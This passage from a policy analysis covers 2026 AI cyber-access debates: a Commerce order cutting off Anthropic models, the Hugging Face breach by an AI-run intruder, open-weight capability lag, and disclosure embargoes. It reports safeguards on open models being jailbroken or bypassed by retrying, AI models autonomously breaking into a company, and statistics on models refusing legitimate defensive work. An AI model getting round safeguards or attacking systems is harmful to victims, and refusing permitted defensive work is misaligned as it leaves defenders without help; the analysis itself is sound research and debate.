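The order hurt some defenders more than others. Fable already passed cybersecurity requests to the older Opus 4.8, which stayed online. Defenders outside Glasswing therefore lost little specialist help, but they lost a better model for writing and repairing code. Glasswing partners with access to Mythos 5 lost its security skills. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, said in remarks Mowshowitz quoted that the restriction shortened the time companies had to prepare before attackers learned to make full use of such models.

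Nobody has published a count of the flaws that went unrepaired because of the order. The number may be small, since Glasswing's partners were already finding flaws faster than maintainers could fix them. The timing of the cutoff matters more than its length, because a security team that lost its main tool while removing an intruder could suffer serious harm in one night. The order allowed no time to switch to another tool.

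Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross to lift the controls, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, organised it, and the signatories included the cryptographer Bruce Schneier and a former NSA AI officer, Vinh Nguyen. They argued in the *Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections* that the government had taken the best models from defenders "without any real risk to justify it". Few of them can have known this first-hand, because Moussouris was the only outside expert known to have read Amazon's report. But their requests about regulation do not depend on the report's contents. They wanted any regulation to be based on scientific evaluation and a democratic rule-making process, to give developers time to fix problems, and to go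 no further than public safety requires.

The order may do more lasting harm by making defenders doubt that American models will stay available. Stamos said companies were rushing to arrange backup contracts with foreign suppliers and to deploy open-weight models, according to Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said nobody had done anything wrong but that his country would be at fault if it did not diversify. These precautions are sensible for a hospital or a ministry, but they work against the US government's aim, because Washington cannot recall an open-weight model.

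### Nationality as a test of trust

If the danger lay in Fable's safeguards, nationality was the wrong test for who should keep access, because a jailbreak works equally well for an American. Even if Anthropic had applied the order exactly as written, American criminals could still have used the model.

The order shut out people who could have helped. Theo Bearman, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, pointed out that AISI could no longer help Anthropic fix the weaknesses that worried Washington. Anthropic's foreign engineers also lost access. Britain's prime minister, Keir Starmer, reportedly asked to exempt British people and companies, but an American official called exempting any country, even a close ally, "completely illogical". Refusing exemptions makes sense if a model is unsafe in anyone's hands, but then Americans should not have been exempt either.

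Nationality is sometimes relevant. A hostile state can pressure its citizens or their families, and American prosecutors can more easily reach a suspect who lives in the United States. These are grounds for closer checks on people with ties to particular governments, but they do not justify treating a Canadian hospital like a Chinese military laboratory, especially since Anthropic already barred access from China.

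Commerce itself partly abandoned the nationality test. The 26 June letter cleared both foreign and American employees of approved organisations, as well as Anthropic's foreign staff. An employee's right to use Mythos 5 now depended on the employer, which the government had assessed, rather than on the employee's nationality. But the first organisations cleared were all American, so Glasswing's foreign partners still had to wait.

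To apply the original order user by user, Anthropic would have needed more than the usual identity check. A passport shows citizenship but not US permanent residency, and the rules do not treat permanent residents as foreign. Many people also reach a model indirectly, through an employer's internal software or an automated agent. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised companies to trace all such connections and work out which foreign staff could use them. Anthropic said it had deployed Fable to hundreds of millions of people. Collecting immigration records on that scale would be a severe intrusion and would reveal very little about who intended to attack a computer.

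An order that set access by organisation could have used existing records. Anthropic knew its Glasswing partners and had consulted the government before adding most of them. On 12 June, officials could have suspended only Fable 5 and left Mythos 5 with the partners they trusted, which is roughly the position they reached two weeks later.

Records of an organisation's legal identity, the people it has authorised and the work they do make a narrower order possible for defenders outside Glasswing. Anthropic has collected much of this information since October from applicants to its verification programme. Officials worried about one customer could now ask the company to suspend that customer, or to limit a model to verified accounts while engineers repair a fault. Officials may still prefer a broader order, as Lutnick did in June when he wanted the model offline.

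### Anthropic's demand for a statutory process

Anthropic objected to how officials had blocked the models, but did not dispute that the government should be able to block an unsafe one. It asked for a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Rozenshtein noted that, days before the order, Amodei had published an essay proposing a power to block models that pose unacceptable risks, with outside assessment to inform its use and safeguards against political favouritism.

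Sacks found it bewildering that a company with these views would resist its first real safety request. But a company can consistently support a power to recall dangerous products and object to a recall made without reasons. Even so, Anthropic handled the day badly. Mowshowitz considered the jailbreak claim baseless but still thought Anthropic should have taken Fable down when asked and argued its case afterwards. Voluntarily pausing Fable for a few days might have kept Mythos 5 running and spared customers most of the outage.

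On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick for the missing reasons. Their letter, which Rep. Liccardo's office published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), contains twelve questions. The members asked whether Commerce had tested every developer's models against the same standard and whether Anthropic had received the facts and a chance to fix the problem. They also asked what would persuade Commerce to lift the controls and who would decide.

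At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at Commerce, said that the order had not been reviewed by other agencies and did not need to be (S&P Global, 2026). He denied that it rested on a phone call from Amazon and said that the government had evaluated the risks itself, but S&P Global's report gives no details of that evaluation. He added that companies now knew Commerce had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the voluntary path in the June executive order. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the administration was making major policy through private letters to single companies instead of rules that apply equally to everyone.

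Later that month, Democrat Ted Lieu, who had signed the questions to Lutnick, and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act after a separate incident involving an OpenAI agent, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026). The bill would write a government shutdown power into law.

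## The Hugging Face breach: a refused defender and an open-weight model

In July 2026, a month after the Commerce Department cut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5, an intruder run entirely by AI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for anyone to share and download. Its security team tried to analyse the break-in with leading commercial models, but this time the models' safeguards, rather than an official order, blocked the defenders' work. The team finished the analysis with a Chinese open-weight model on its own computers.

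### Seventeen thousand events

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described the break-in. The intruder used a malicious dataset to run code on one of the company's processing machines, then collected passwords and keys and spread through several groups of internal servers over a weekend. Hugging Face noticed because it already used language models to separate real warnings from the daily noise in its security data. Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI (2026) confirmed that the intruder was a combination of its own models, which it had been testing with reduced refusals.

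The responders had to work out what the intruder had touched, because any key they failed to replace might let it back in. The intruder's log contained more than 17,000 events, some of them decoys. The team used AI agents to read the whole log, rebuild the timeline, list the affected keys and separate real damage from decoys. The company says this took hours, while such work usually takes days.

The agents' first attempt failed when the team sent the log to frontier models through commercial services and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. The team then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Running the model in-house also kept the stolen keys recorded in the log from leaving Hugging Face's systems.

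The refusal seems to have done little damage. Hugging Face closed the flaw, rebuilt the affected machines and found no tampering with its public models or the software it distributes. Its team was already containing the intrusion when OpenAI's staff made contact. But Hugging Face is an unusual victim, with AI engineers, powerful computers and long experience of open-weight models. If a provider had blocked a hospital's requests on a Saturday night, the hospital's staff would probably have had to read the log by hand.

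Hugging Face's business depends on open models, so it had a reason to present the breach as a case for them. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, used OpenAI's announcement to call for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere". The disclosure was more restrained. It advised defenders to have a capable model tested and ready on their own machines before an attack, and added that this was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

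### Why the safeguards refused

To investigate a break-in, a responder has to show the model the attacker's commands, exploit code and the messages that controlled the captured machines. An attacker whose exploit has stopped working might send the same material and ask what went wrong, so a filter cannot tell the responder from the attacker.

Cory Ondrejka is the technology chief of Onebrief, which sells planning software to the military, and he has a commercial interest in the rules. He wants American defenders to have much better access, but in *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It* (2026), he accepted that the safeguards were responding to a real danger, since reconstructing an exploit takes the same skill as building one.

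Older tests found the same problem on a small scale. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the requests that student defenders sent during a competition, and 18.9% of those about incident response. The rate ranged from 6.6% for the open-weight Llama 3.3 to 19.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. None of the models refused any log analysis, which is what Hugging Face was doing. Hugging Face's requests were probably refused because its log was full of working attack material, while an ordinary log mostly records who connected and when.

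Claiming authority raised the refusal rate most when a request contained words such as "exploit" or "payload". The models refused 28.7% of those requests without such a claim and 50% with one. This is bad for honest users but has some justification, because attackers make the same claim. All three models are old, so the percentages are out of date, but Hugging Face's experience suggests that newer safeguards had not solved the underlying problem.

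A person can sometimes get around a refusal by rewording the question. In the study, removing the claim of authority from such requests cut refusals from 21.8% to 13.7%. Hugging Face could not do much rewording, because its agents were working through thousands of events and rewriting the intruder's commands until they looked harmless would have destroyed the evidence. Before the first request arrived, the provider needed to know who would be sending it.

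### Would verification have helped?

Hugging Face does not appear to have had verified access from OpenAI when it was attacked. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that it had brought the company into its Trusted Access programme, and it encouraged other defenders to apply. The programme had been running since February and took applications from organisations, so Hugging Face could have tried to join earlier. Neither company's account mentions an application before the breach.

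OpenAI did not say how long approval took. Hugging Face was in the programme little more than a week after it detected the intruder, but OpenAI had a strong reason to hurry because its own models had just attacked the applicant. An ordinary company might have waited longer. Anthropic currently aims to approve applicants for its lowest tier, which covers responding to break-ins, in two days. Even two days would be too slow for an analysis that Hugging Face's team finished in hours, so verification helps in an emergency only if the defender has arranged it beforehand.

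Even then, verification might not have been enough. Hugging Face did not name the providers that blocked it, and approval from OpenAI does not carry over to an account with Anthropic or Google. A verified team would also have had to send live passwords and keys to an outside company, or remove them from the log first. Some victims will prefer an in-house model for that reason alone, however freely providers grant access.

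Developers have since made this kind of work easier, with Daybreak Blue in August, Anthropic's tier for incident responders in October and its less obstructive safeguards in November. Anthropic had promised verification in April, so the breach does not fully explain these changes. A victim that has not applied is still subject to the general filters. Giving easily identified companies provisional approval within an hour, followed by a full review, would help more than improving the application form.

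### How far behind the open models are

The open-weight model GLM-5.2 was good enough to read an attacker's log. How long a restriction on closed models can last depends on how soon open-weight models can also carry out the attacks that closed models make possible.

In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated how long open-weight models take to match closed ones. Researchers gave both kinds of model the same tests, found the earlier closed model that each open one matched, and counted the months between their releases. One set of tests had 70 short tasks, ranging from problems for a technically minded beginner to work for an expert with ten years' experience, and each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as the best closed models of February. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, matched a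 closed model released five months earlier.

The second kind of test simulated attacks on a company network, including the 32-step attack that Mythos Preview had been the first to complete. AISI thinks a human expert would need about 20 hours for that attack. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. AISI therefore put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

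AISI gives the network result less weight because it has only a few such networks, and none had defenders who might notice and respond. It also made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance, so an attacker who adapted one for hacking might find it somewhat closer to the frontier than the estimate suggests.

Another July result looked much more reassuring. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall in a joint British and American government assessment, while the top American models averaged 76.2%. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes results from ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build a complete exploit for a known vulnerability. But a large gap in scores does not necessarily mean a long delay. Closed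 models had improved sharply in spring, so an open model could score far below them and still be only a few months behind.

The autumn results support this. Barry's estimate of six to seven months dates from October and uses an index of cyber ability kept by the research group Epoch AI. On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that Moonshot's newer model had reached the level of Anthropic's June model on three new networks with stronger security. Moonshot had published the model's weights in November.

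| Published | Test | Open-weight model | What it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July, AISI | 70 short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| July, AISI | 70 short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| July, AISI | 32-step network attack | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| October, Barry | Epoch AI's cyber index | GLM-5.3 | Best closed models of the time | 6–7 months |
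| December, AISI | Three harder networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 | About 5 months |

The last row matters most for Glasswing. In July, AISI warned that its figures could not be used to predict whether open developers would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview made in spring. They did so by November, about seven months after Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous to release. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot measured its model's ability to write working exploits and deliberately reduced it before publishing the weights. Either the reduction was modest or success on these networks depends more on other skills.

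Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 completed AISI's hardest network, and closed models have improved since then, as the Zero Energy results show. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind closed ones, anyone will be able to download a model as skilled as the Astra models in the first half of 2027.

The safeguards on open models themselves offer little protection. Anthropic's researchers got past GLM-5.3's safeguards with simple methods between 64% and 100% of the time, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, GLM-5.3's developer, but AISI got similar results with other open models, and got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals just by trying the task again. Price will not stop many attackers either. At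 list prices, AISI's long network test cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

### Saxe's case for wide access

Two weeks before the Hugging Face disclosure, the security researcher Joshua Saxe (2026) argued in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* that restricting closed models hurts defenders more than attackers. He reasoned that attackers already have open-weight models only a few months behind the best. They can remove the refusals from these models and train them further for hacking, which they cannot do with a closed model. He also thinks serious attackers will avoid closed models because the developers employ teams to watch for them and block them.

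Defenders, meanwhile, have advantages that a better model would increase. They outnumber attackers, own far more computing power and control the software under attack, so they can check it before release. Saxe also thinks defenders have more to gain from AI, because skilled, well-funded attackers can already break into almost any organisation by traditional means. He concluded that developers should offer their best security models widely, with monitoring, abuse detection and a rapid response to misuse.

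Saxe wants American developers to release stronger open-weight models too, although he accepts that this would help some attackers. He worries more about companies letting models under China's influence run commands on their servers. Hugging Face soon became an example when the American company had to analyze evidence of a break-in with a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, because American models refused the task. Running GLM-5.2 on its own machines protected the company's data but did not rule out a fault hidden in the model, which is a good reason to follow the company's advice to vet a model in advance.

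Saxe's argument is weakest in assuming that attackers will mostly avoid closed models. OpenAI and Anthropic have both dealt with people misusing hosted models, and the British findings below show a market for access to them. Monitoring can still make wide access safer than an open release, but it has to catch the attackers who do use closed models.

His confidence that wider access favours defenders is also open to doubt. David Chismon of the NCSC argues in *One does not simply defend agentically* that defenders cannot use AI in the way attackers can. He quotes the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that offensive problems are technical and defensive ones political. An attacker who finds a weak server can use it immediately, while a defender may need three departments to agree before it can be switched off for repairs, and a better model does not speed up that agreement.

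Saxe wrote in July that "the sky is not falling", and pointed out that AI had mostly improved existing methods of attack, which was a fair reading at the time. After a run of critical vulnerability disclosures that some called "Black October", Lambert (2026) wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that the cyber risks of AI had started to materialise. He also saw that security teams were under strain but were bringing in more people to patch, which he took as a sign that the system was working.

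### What a short delay can buy

The main reply to Saxe is that a head start of a few months is valuable to defenders. AISI calls the gap preparation time, when defenders with the best closed models can act before the same skills become available without safeguards. Anthropic made the same argument for Glasswing, and Fasano and colleagues repeated it in September while acknowledging that comparable models "have now arrived".

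Some evidence suggests that defenders used the time. Martin (2026), in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reported on 3 November that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in a month. Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. Many tools and teams contributed to those repairs, so nobody can say how many depended on keeping the best models from everyone else.

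But a patch protects people only after they install it, and open-weight models have made the wait more dangerous. Firefox's developers publish the code for a security fix before the update containing it reaches users. In a controlled test for Epoch AI, Lee found that GLM-5.3 could work backwards from such fixes to the flaws and build exploits that needed only one click from the victim (*Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*). It succeeded for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each. More than 200 million people use Firefox (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026).

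Defenders can use the delay to find flaws that attackers do not know about. But once they publish a fix, an attacker can use a weaker model to work out the flaw from the fix, and such a model is already free to download.

Saxe's critics also point out that an intruder can steal a verified defender's login. Ondrejka, who argues for verified access, concedes this and adds that an insider could use a self-hosted model with its safety controls removed. The Hugging Face intruder had collected keys to the company's cloud systems. If the company had kept a key to a cyber-permissive model in the same place, the intruder might have taken that too, during the emergency in which the defenders needed it. An organisation with this kind of access should keep its credentials separate from the systems it expects to investigate.

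Outsiders reportedly gained access to Mythos Preview even when only about 50 organisations had it, which weakens the objection that wide access would lead to theft. The developer of a closed model can at least detect odd behaviour and cancel a stolen account, but nobody can do this with a copy of GLM-5.3.

### Cheap models and resold accounts

The NCSC's findings of 24 November give the best public account of what attackers were using. Organisations in several sectors had reported attacks with what the agency calls "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that connect a language model to hacking tools and let it plan, try something, read the result and try again. According to Martin, the NCSC attributed the attacks' low cost to the wide availability of such programs "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

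An API connects a customer's software to a hosted model. A reseller obtains accounts and charges other people a fee to send requests through them, so the developer sees the reseller's account and may never learn who the real user is. Attackers who buy this access evidently think hosted models are worth paying for despite the monitoring. The NCSC did not say which models they used, and its findings do not show that anyone had resold access to Mythos or to OpenAI's permissive models.

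The framework that attracted the most attention was Artex. It was reportedly used to break into the European Commission in October, and the FBI warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it. Compared with a person working without such tools, the frameworks are faster, search more thoroughly, learn immediately from failed attempts and cost little to run against many targets. Their noisy network activity makes them easy to detect, though the NCSC warned that later versions might be stealthier.

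The NCSC thinks good practice would have stopped nearly all of these attacks. Following it doesn't require a frontier model. Saxe's priorities are much the same: exposed administration pages, missing two-factor authentication and software with known vulnerabilities. The NCSC can only count attacks that somebody noticed, so it might have missed a group that used a better model without being detected.

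The NCSC sounded more worried a week later, on 1 December, when its *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* warned that the progress of frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". The two statements are compatible, because the first described attacks in the autumn, mostly on organisations that had neglected the basics, while the second was about what the newest models can do. Good practice will still stop a careless attacker with a cheap model, but the Astra results from the same day suggest that it may not be enough against the next generation of models.

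### What this means for a list and for an application form

Open-weight models limit how long central selection can work. A list of approved defenders can keep a new skill scarce for perhaps four to seven months. After that, leaving a hospital off the list no longer keeps the skill from a determined attacker, but the hospital still has to find the staff and hardware to run an open model or do without. This limit applies to government lists as well as company lists, because the US government exempts open-weight models from its vetting scheme.

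Anthropic's April list would have reached that point in November, when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Anthropic had opened Mythos to applicants by then, so its timing was reasonable. The Astra generation will be a harder test, because OpenAI still gives individuals who pass its checks no extra help from those models.

Choosing defenders in advance also works poorly in emergencies. Selectors can estimate how many people depend on a company's software, but they cannot know whom an intruder will attack next. Hugging Face needed help reading the log from its own servers, and a patch from a better-placed company would not have provided that.

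Distributed verification suits this kind of defender better than central selection does, if the defender has applied in time. Hugging Face apparently had not gone through verification, so the case is not evidence that verification failed, but it shows that even a technically sophisticated organisation can remain outside a scheme open to thousands until after it is attacked. Developers could reduce the problem by inviting likely targets to enrol, and insurers or regulators could ask whether a company has enrolled, much as they ask about backups.

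The resellers are a bigger problem for verification than for a short list. To catch an approved user who sells access, the developer has to notice that one account is working on the systems of many unrelated organisations, but a security firm with many clients looks similar. That ambiguity makes Anthropic's rule that such firms must apply separately to serve clients more reasonable, although it adds paperwork.

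Both principles also have to account for skills that open models already provide. If a free model can analyse malware, refusing to do so for an honest responder protects very little. Developers still have some reason to keep filters on hosted models, because attackers who rent access seem to prefer that to running their own models. But a developer that knows which skills are freely available could relax its safeguards on those first, at least for verified defenders, and reserve its strictest checks for what no open model can yet do.

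## Who is told of a flaw before it is fixed: Meltdown, Microsoft's partners and the 2026 cryptography findings

Software and chip makers had to decide whom to tell first about security flaws long before they had to decide who gets powerful AI models. The maker of a product needs to know about a serious flaw so that it can write a fix. Large customers want to know early so that they can test the fix, and security firms want to know so that they can block attacks in the meantime. But anyone who is told could leak the information, and a leak gives attackers a target before anyone has a patch. The usual compromise is an embargo, in which a small group learns of the flaw and agrees to keep it secret until a set date.

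Access to models involves the same trade-off, and the lists of who gets it first tend to look like embargo lists, with the biggest suppliers at the top. But a secret about a flaw loses most of its value once users have installed the patch, so a company outside the embargo is worse off for weeks or months and then catches up. A model keeps finding new flaws for as long as someone runs it, so a defender without one keeps falling behind, and a thief who steals one gains far more than a single secret. However, a developer can monitor how customers use a model and close an account, which gives it more control than a vendor that can't take back what it has told a partner.

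It is also easier to justify telling only a few firms about a flaw than giving only a few firms access to a model. Only a handful of firms can repair a processor or the operating systems that run on it, so telling a hospital would not produce a patch any sooner. But a hospital with access to a model could search its own programs for flaws. If choosing a few firms causes trouble even with a hardware flaw, it will probably cause more with models.

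### Meltdown and Spectre

Modern processors save time by predicting which instructions will come next and running them early. When a prediction is wrong, the processor discards the result, but traces remain, and a malicious program can use them to work out data it isn't allowed to read. Two flaws of this kind, Meltdown and Spectre, affected most computers in use in 2017. They worried cloud providers most, because many customers share one machine and one customer could read another's passwords.

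Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws, reported the processor flaws to Intel and other companies in June 2017. It extended its usual 90-day deadline to 9 January 2018. Intel (2018) told four House committee chairmen that a core group of companies developed the fixes during that time. Intel then told certain customers, including computer manufacturers and cloud providers, what they needed to know to install the fixes, on condition that they stayed silent until the deadline. It planned to brief governments before that date.

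The story came out about a week early. Linux developers had been making large and oddly explained changes to their public code, outsiders guessed the reason, and the technology site The Register published it. Google released the details on 3 January. US-CERT, which issued the federal government's cyber warnings, and CERT/CC, a university-based centre that coordinates disclosure between companies, found out from Google's release.

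Intel reportedly alerted a group of customers that included Chinese firms before it told the US government, according to Nextgov's *Senators vexed by slow pace of Spectre/Meltdown disclosures* (2018). The Wall Street Journal named Lenovo and Alibaba among them. No public evidence shows that Chinese agencies learned of the flaws this way, but the order in which Intel told people is hard to defend. At a Senate hearing on 11 July 2018, the committee's chairman, John Thune, said that only IBM had reported contacting the government before 3 January. He added that no vendor had brought in CERT/CC, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Slam Private Sector for Meltdown and Spectre Secrecy*.

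In its first advisory, CERT/CC told users to replace their processors, but it soon changed its advice to installing updates. A few weeks' warning would probably have prevented that mistake. Joyent, an American cloud provider owned by Samsung, also found out with the public, and its technology chief complained to the Wall Street Journal that others had had a six-month head start. The volunteers behind the operating system FreeBSD got warning in late December, and those behind OpenBSD got none. They had to rush work that the largest cloud companies had had months to prepare. Intel knew of no attack that had used either flaw, so the known harm from leaving these groups out was rushed work and bad advice, which nobody has quantified.

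The House committee asked whether Intel had considered the effect of secrecy on sectors such as healthcare and energy. Intel replied that most industrial control computers cannot run untrusted programs and so faced little risk. It argued that telling their operators early would have made a leak more likely without speeding up the repairs. The Gazette reported that Intel also saw no need to inform the authorities while hackers were not exploiting the flaws.

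Intel was probably right that a power company could not have helped write the patch, but power companies still have to install it. Thune and Representative Greg Walden later wrote to CERT/CC that poor coordination "can significantly increase the risks" when companies that must test patches extensively get late notice, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *House and Senate Leaders Request Follow Up on Spectre and Meltdown Vulnerabilities*. Intel's experience supports their point. Later in January it told customers to stop installing one of its updates because the update was making some machines restart unexpectedly.

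CyberScoop's *Senators question vulnerability disclosure process* described the difficulty as informing enough vendors to get a flaw fixed without informing so many that it leaks. CERT/CC was an easy case, since keeping such secrets is part of its job. At the hearing, Senator Bill Nelson asked, "what about the next one?" Congress passed no rule about who must be told first and left the decision to the industry.

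### The Microsoft Active Protections Program

By then, Microsoft had been sharing flaw information with a larger, more stable group for almost ten years. It announced the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP) in 2008 because attackers were writing exploits faster and security firms needed more time. Microsoft gives members details of flaws before its monthly security update, and they use these to update antivirus software and network monitors to recognise attacks. This protects customers who have not yet installed the patch.

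According to Microsoft's *Security through collaboration*, MAPP originally required members to sell protection against network or host-based attacks and to serve many Microsoft customers. A town's water utility therefore cannot join, but it benefits if its antivirus supplier is a member. Microsoft's *MAPP Criteria* now describes open enrolment for security suppliers under "objective, measurable, and tailored" criteria. In 2021 Bloomberg reported that MAPP had about 80 member companies, around ten of them Chinese.

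The Advance Notification Service, the tier above entry level, is for experienced members who have used the information well and share what they know about threats. According to an older Microsoft description, they receive data five days before the update. The third tier, MAPP Validate, is by invitation only, and its members test Microsoft's guidance before others get it. The programme thus moves from something close to distributed verification at the entry tier to central selection at the top, much as Anthropic's application scheme does. Microsoft sets and applies the criteria at every tier.

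Three episodes have raised the question of whether members leaked.

| Episode | Reason to suspect a member | What Microsoft established publicly | What Microsoft did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Desktop, 2012 | Exploit code on a Chinese website contained data that Microsoft had sent to members | One member broke its confidentiality agreement | Expelled the member and tightened its controls |
| Exchange, 2021 | Attack tools resembled sample code that members had received days earlier | Nothing about a member | Considered revising the programme |
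| SharePoint, 2025 | Attacks began the day before the patch, after members had received notice | Nothing about a member | Stopped giving sample attack code to firms in some countries, including China |

Only the 2012 leak is proven. Exploit code for a flaw in Remote Desktop, which lets people control a Windows computer from elsewhere, appeared within days of the March patch. Luigi Auriemma, who had discovered the flaw, recognised in the code the data he had submitted with his report. Because that data was identifiable, Microsoft could trace the leak at least as far as its own programme. In May it named Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, a Chinese maker of network security equipment, as the member responsible.

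The evidence from 2021 is weaker. A group that Microsoft linked to China had been breaking into Exchange email servers since at least January. Microsoft sent members its sample code on 23 February, so a member's leak cannot explain those first attacks. A much broader wave began around 28 February, two days before the patch, with tools that resembled the sample. The Wall Street Journal reported that Microsoft was investigating whether a partner had leaked the code to these later attackers. They could also have obtained it from someone else, or passed it from one group to another.

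SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents, is a similar case. Microsoft saw the first attempts to exploit the flaws on 7 July 2025, about two weeks after members began receiving notices. That timing is consistent with a leak but doesn't prove one, because attackers could have found the flaws in other ways. A researcher had demonstrated an attack at a hacking contest in May, which showed skilled attackers that there was something to find. Microsoft's first patch was also incomplete, so later attackers could learn from the patch itself.

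Microsoft acted on the suspicion anyway. In August 2025 Bloomberg reported that Microsoft had stopped sending sample attack code to members in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government. Those members would instead get a general written description when the patch came out. China has had such a rule since 2021, with a deadline of 48 hours. Microsoft now excludes partners with a disclosure obligation from MAPP's advanced tiers.

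This rule was better targeted than the nationality test in the Fable order because it concerns a specific legal duty that could lead a company to disclose a secret to a government, and a company can find out in advance whether the duty applies to it. The drawback is that customers of honest Chinese security firms get protection later than other people. Microsoft could have written the rule in 2021, when the Chinese law took effect a few months after the Exchange attacks, but it waited four years, until after another set of attacks.

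### The cryptography findings of late 2026

Encryption relies on mathematical problems that nobody can solve quickly. If someone finds a shortcut, no single company can patch it, because browsers, bank systems and chips around the world use the same mathematics. Replacing that mathematics usually takes years, so a secret about the shortcut stays dangerous for much longer than one about a flaw in a processor or an email server. This makes the cryptography case more similar to the problem of who gets access to powerful AI models.

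On 2 December, the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. They did not say which cryptography was affected, and they saw no "immediate and widespread threat", as Matishak and Martin reported in *Feds* (2026). The NSA urged those who run the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand future quantum computers.

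Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that each had found cryptographic weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and do not affect the post-quantum standards set by NIST, the US standards agency. The companies had reported them promptly to the government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

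In private conversations that began in the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government of unexpectedly fast progress, according to VandeHei (2026) in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*. The administration then asked the companies to pause. The New York Times reported that the NSA also wanted further work limited to a small team that coordinated with the agency.

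Accounts differ on how far the pause went. VandeHei could not tell whether every company had complied. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that all three had, with Anthropic holding off since October and Google since November (Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026). The companies' joint statement does not mention a pause. On 8 December the NSA pushed back on the reports (Barrett, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI after reports it asked labs*, 2026), but it did not say whether it had made the request (DiMolfetta, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*, 2026).

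The same Reuters sources said the NSA was considering rules that would require people in the AI industry to have a US security clearance for sensitive work on cryptography. The agency would also get the first look at any significant code-breaking result. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. One source said that some cryptographers from other countries could lose the right to see their own work. This differs from MAPP, where a member loses early access to someone else's discovery.

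### Careful disclosure and a pause in research

Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, accepts much of this secrecy. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026), she welcomed closer coordination between AI companies, security agencies and researchers, and called responsible disclosure essential when people need time to assess a threat and respond. But she objected to slowing the research itself, arguing that people trust cryptography because it has survived decades of open attempts to break it, and that stopping those attempts would remove the reason for that trust. She also doubted that mathematics would stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument is common among cryptographers, and Anthropic and OpenAI cited it in their statement.

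The case for pausing the research is that results can't be stolen if they haven't been produced. American intelligence officials feared that China would take the companies' work and use it to break encryption. Sam Altman of OpenAI said on a podcast that "who sees what when" was a decision for the government, and called cryptography a "huge national security issue". Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused*, also wanted the government to decide, because someone has to and it is the best equipped.

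Mowshowitz was less sure that a pause would work for long, and thought it would help for somewhere between a few months and a year or two. A thief who took the models themselves could repeat the research, and general progress in AI makes that research easier for everyone. Meanwhile, the American companies would not know what was about to break. One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic had already lost nearly two months, when some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind. Mowshowitz expected Chinese developers to need about a year to make such discoveries.

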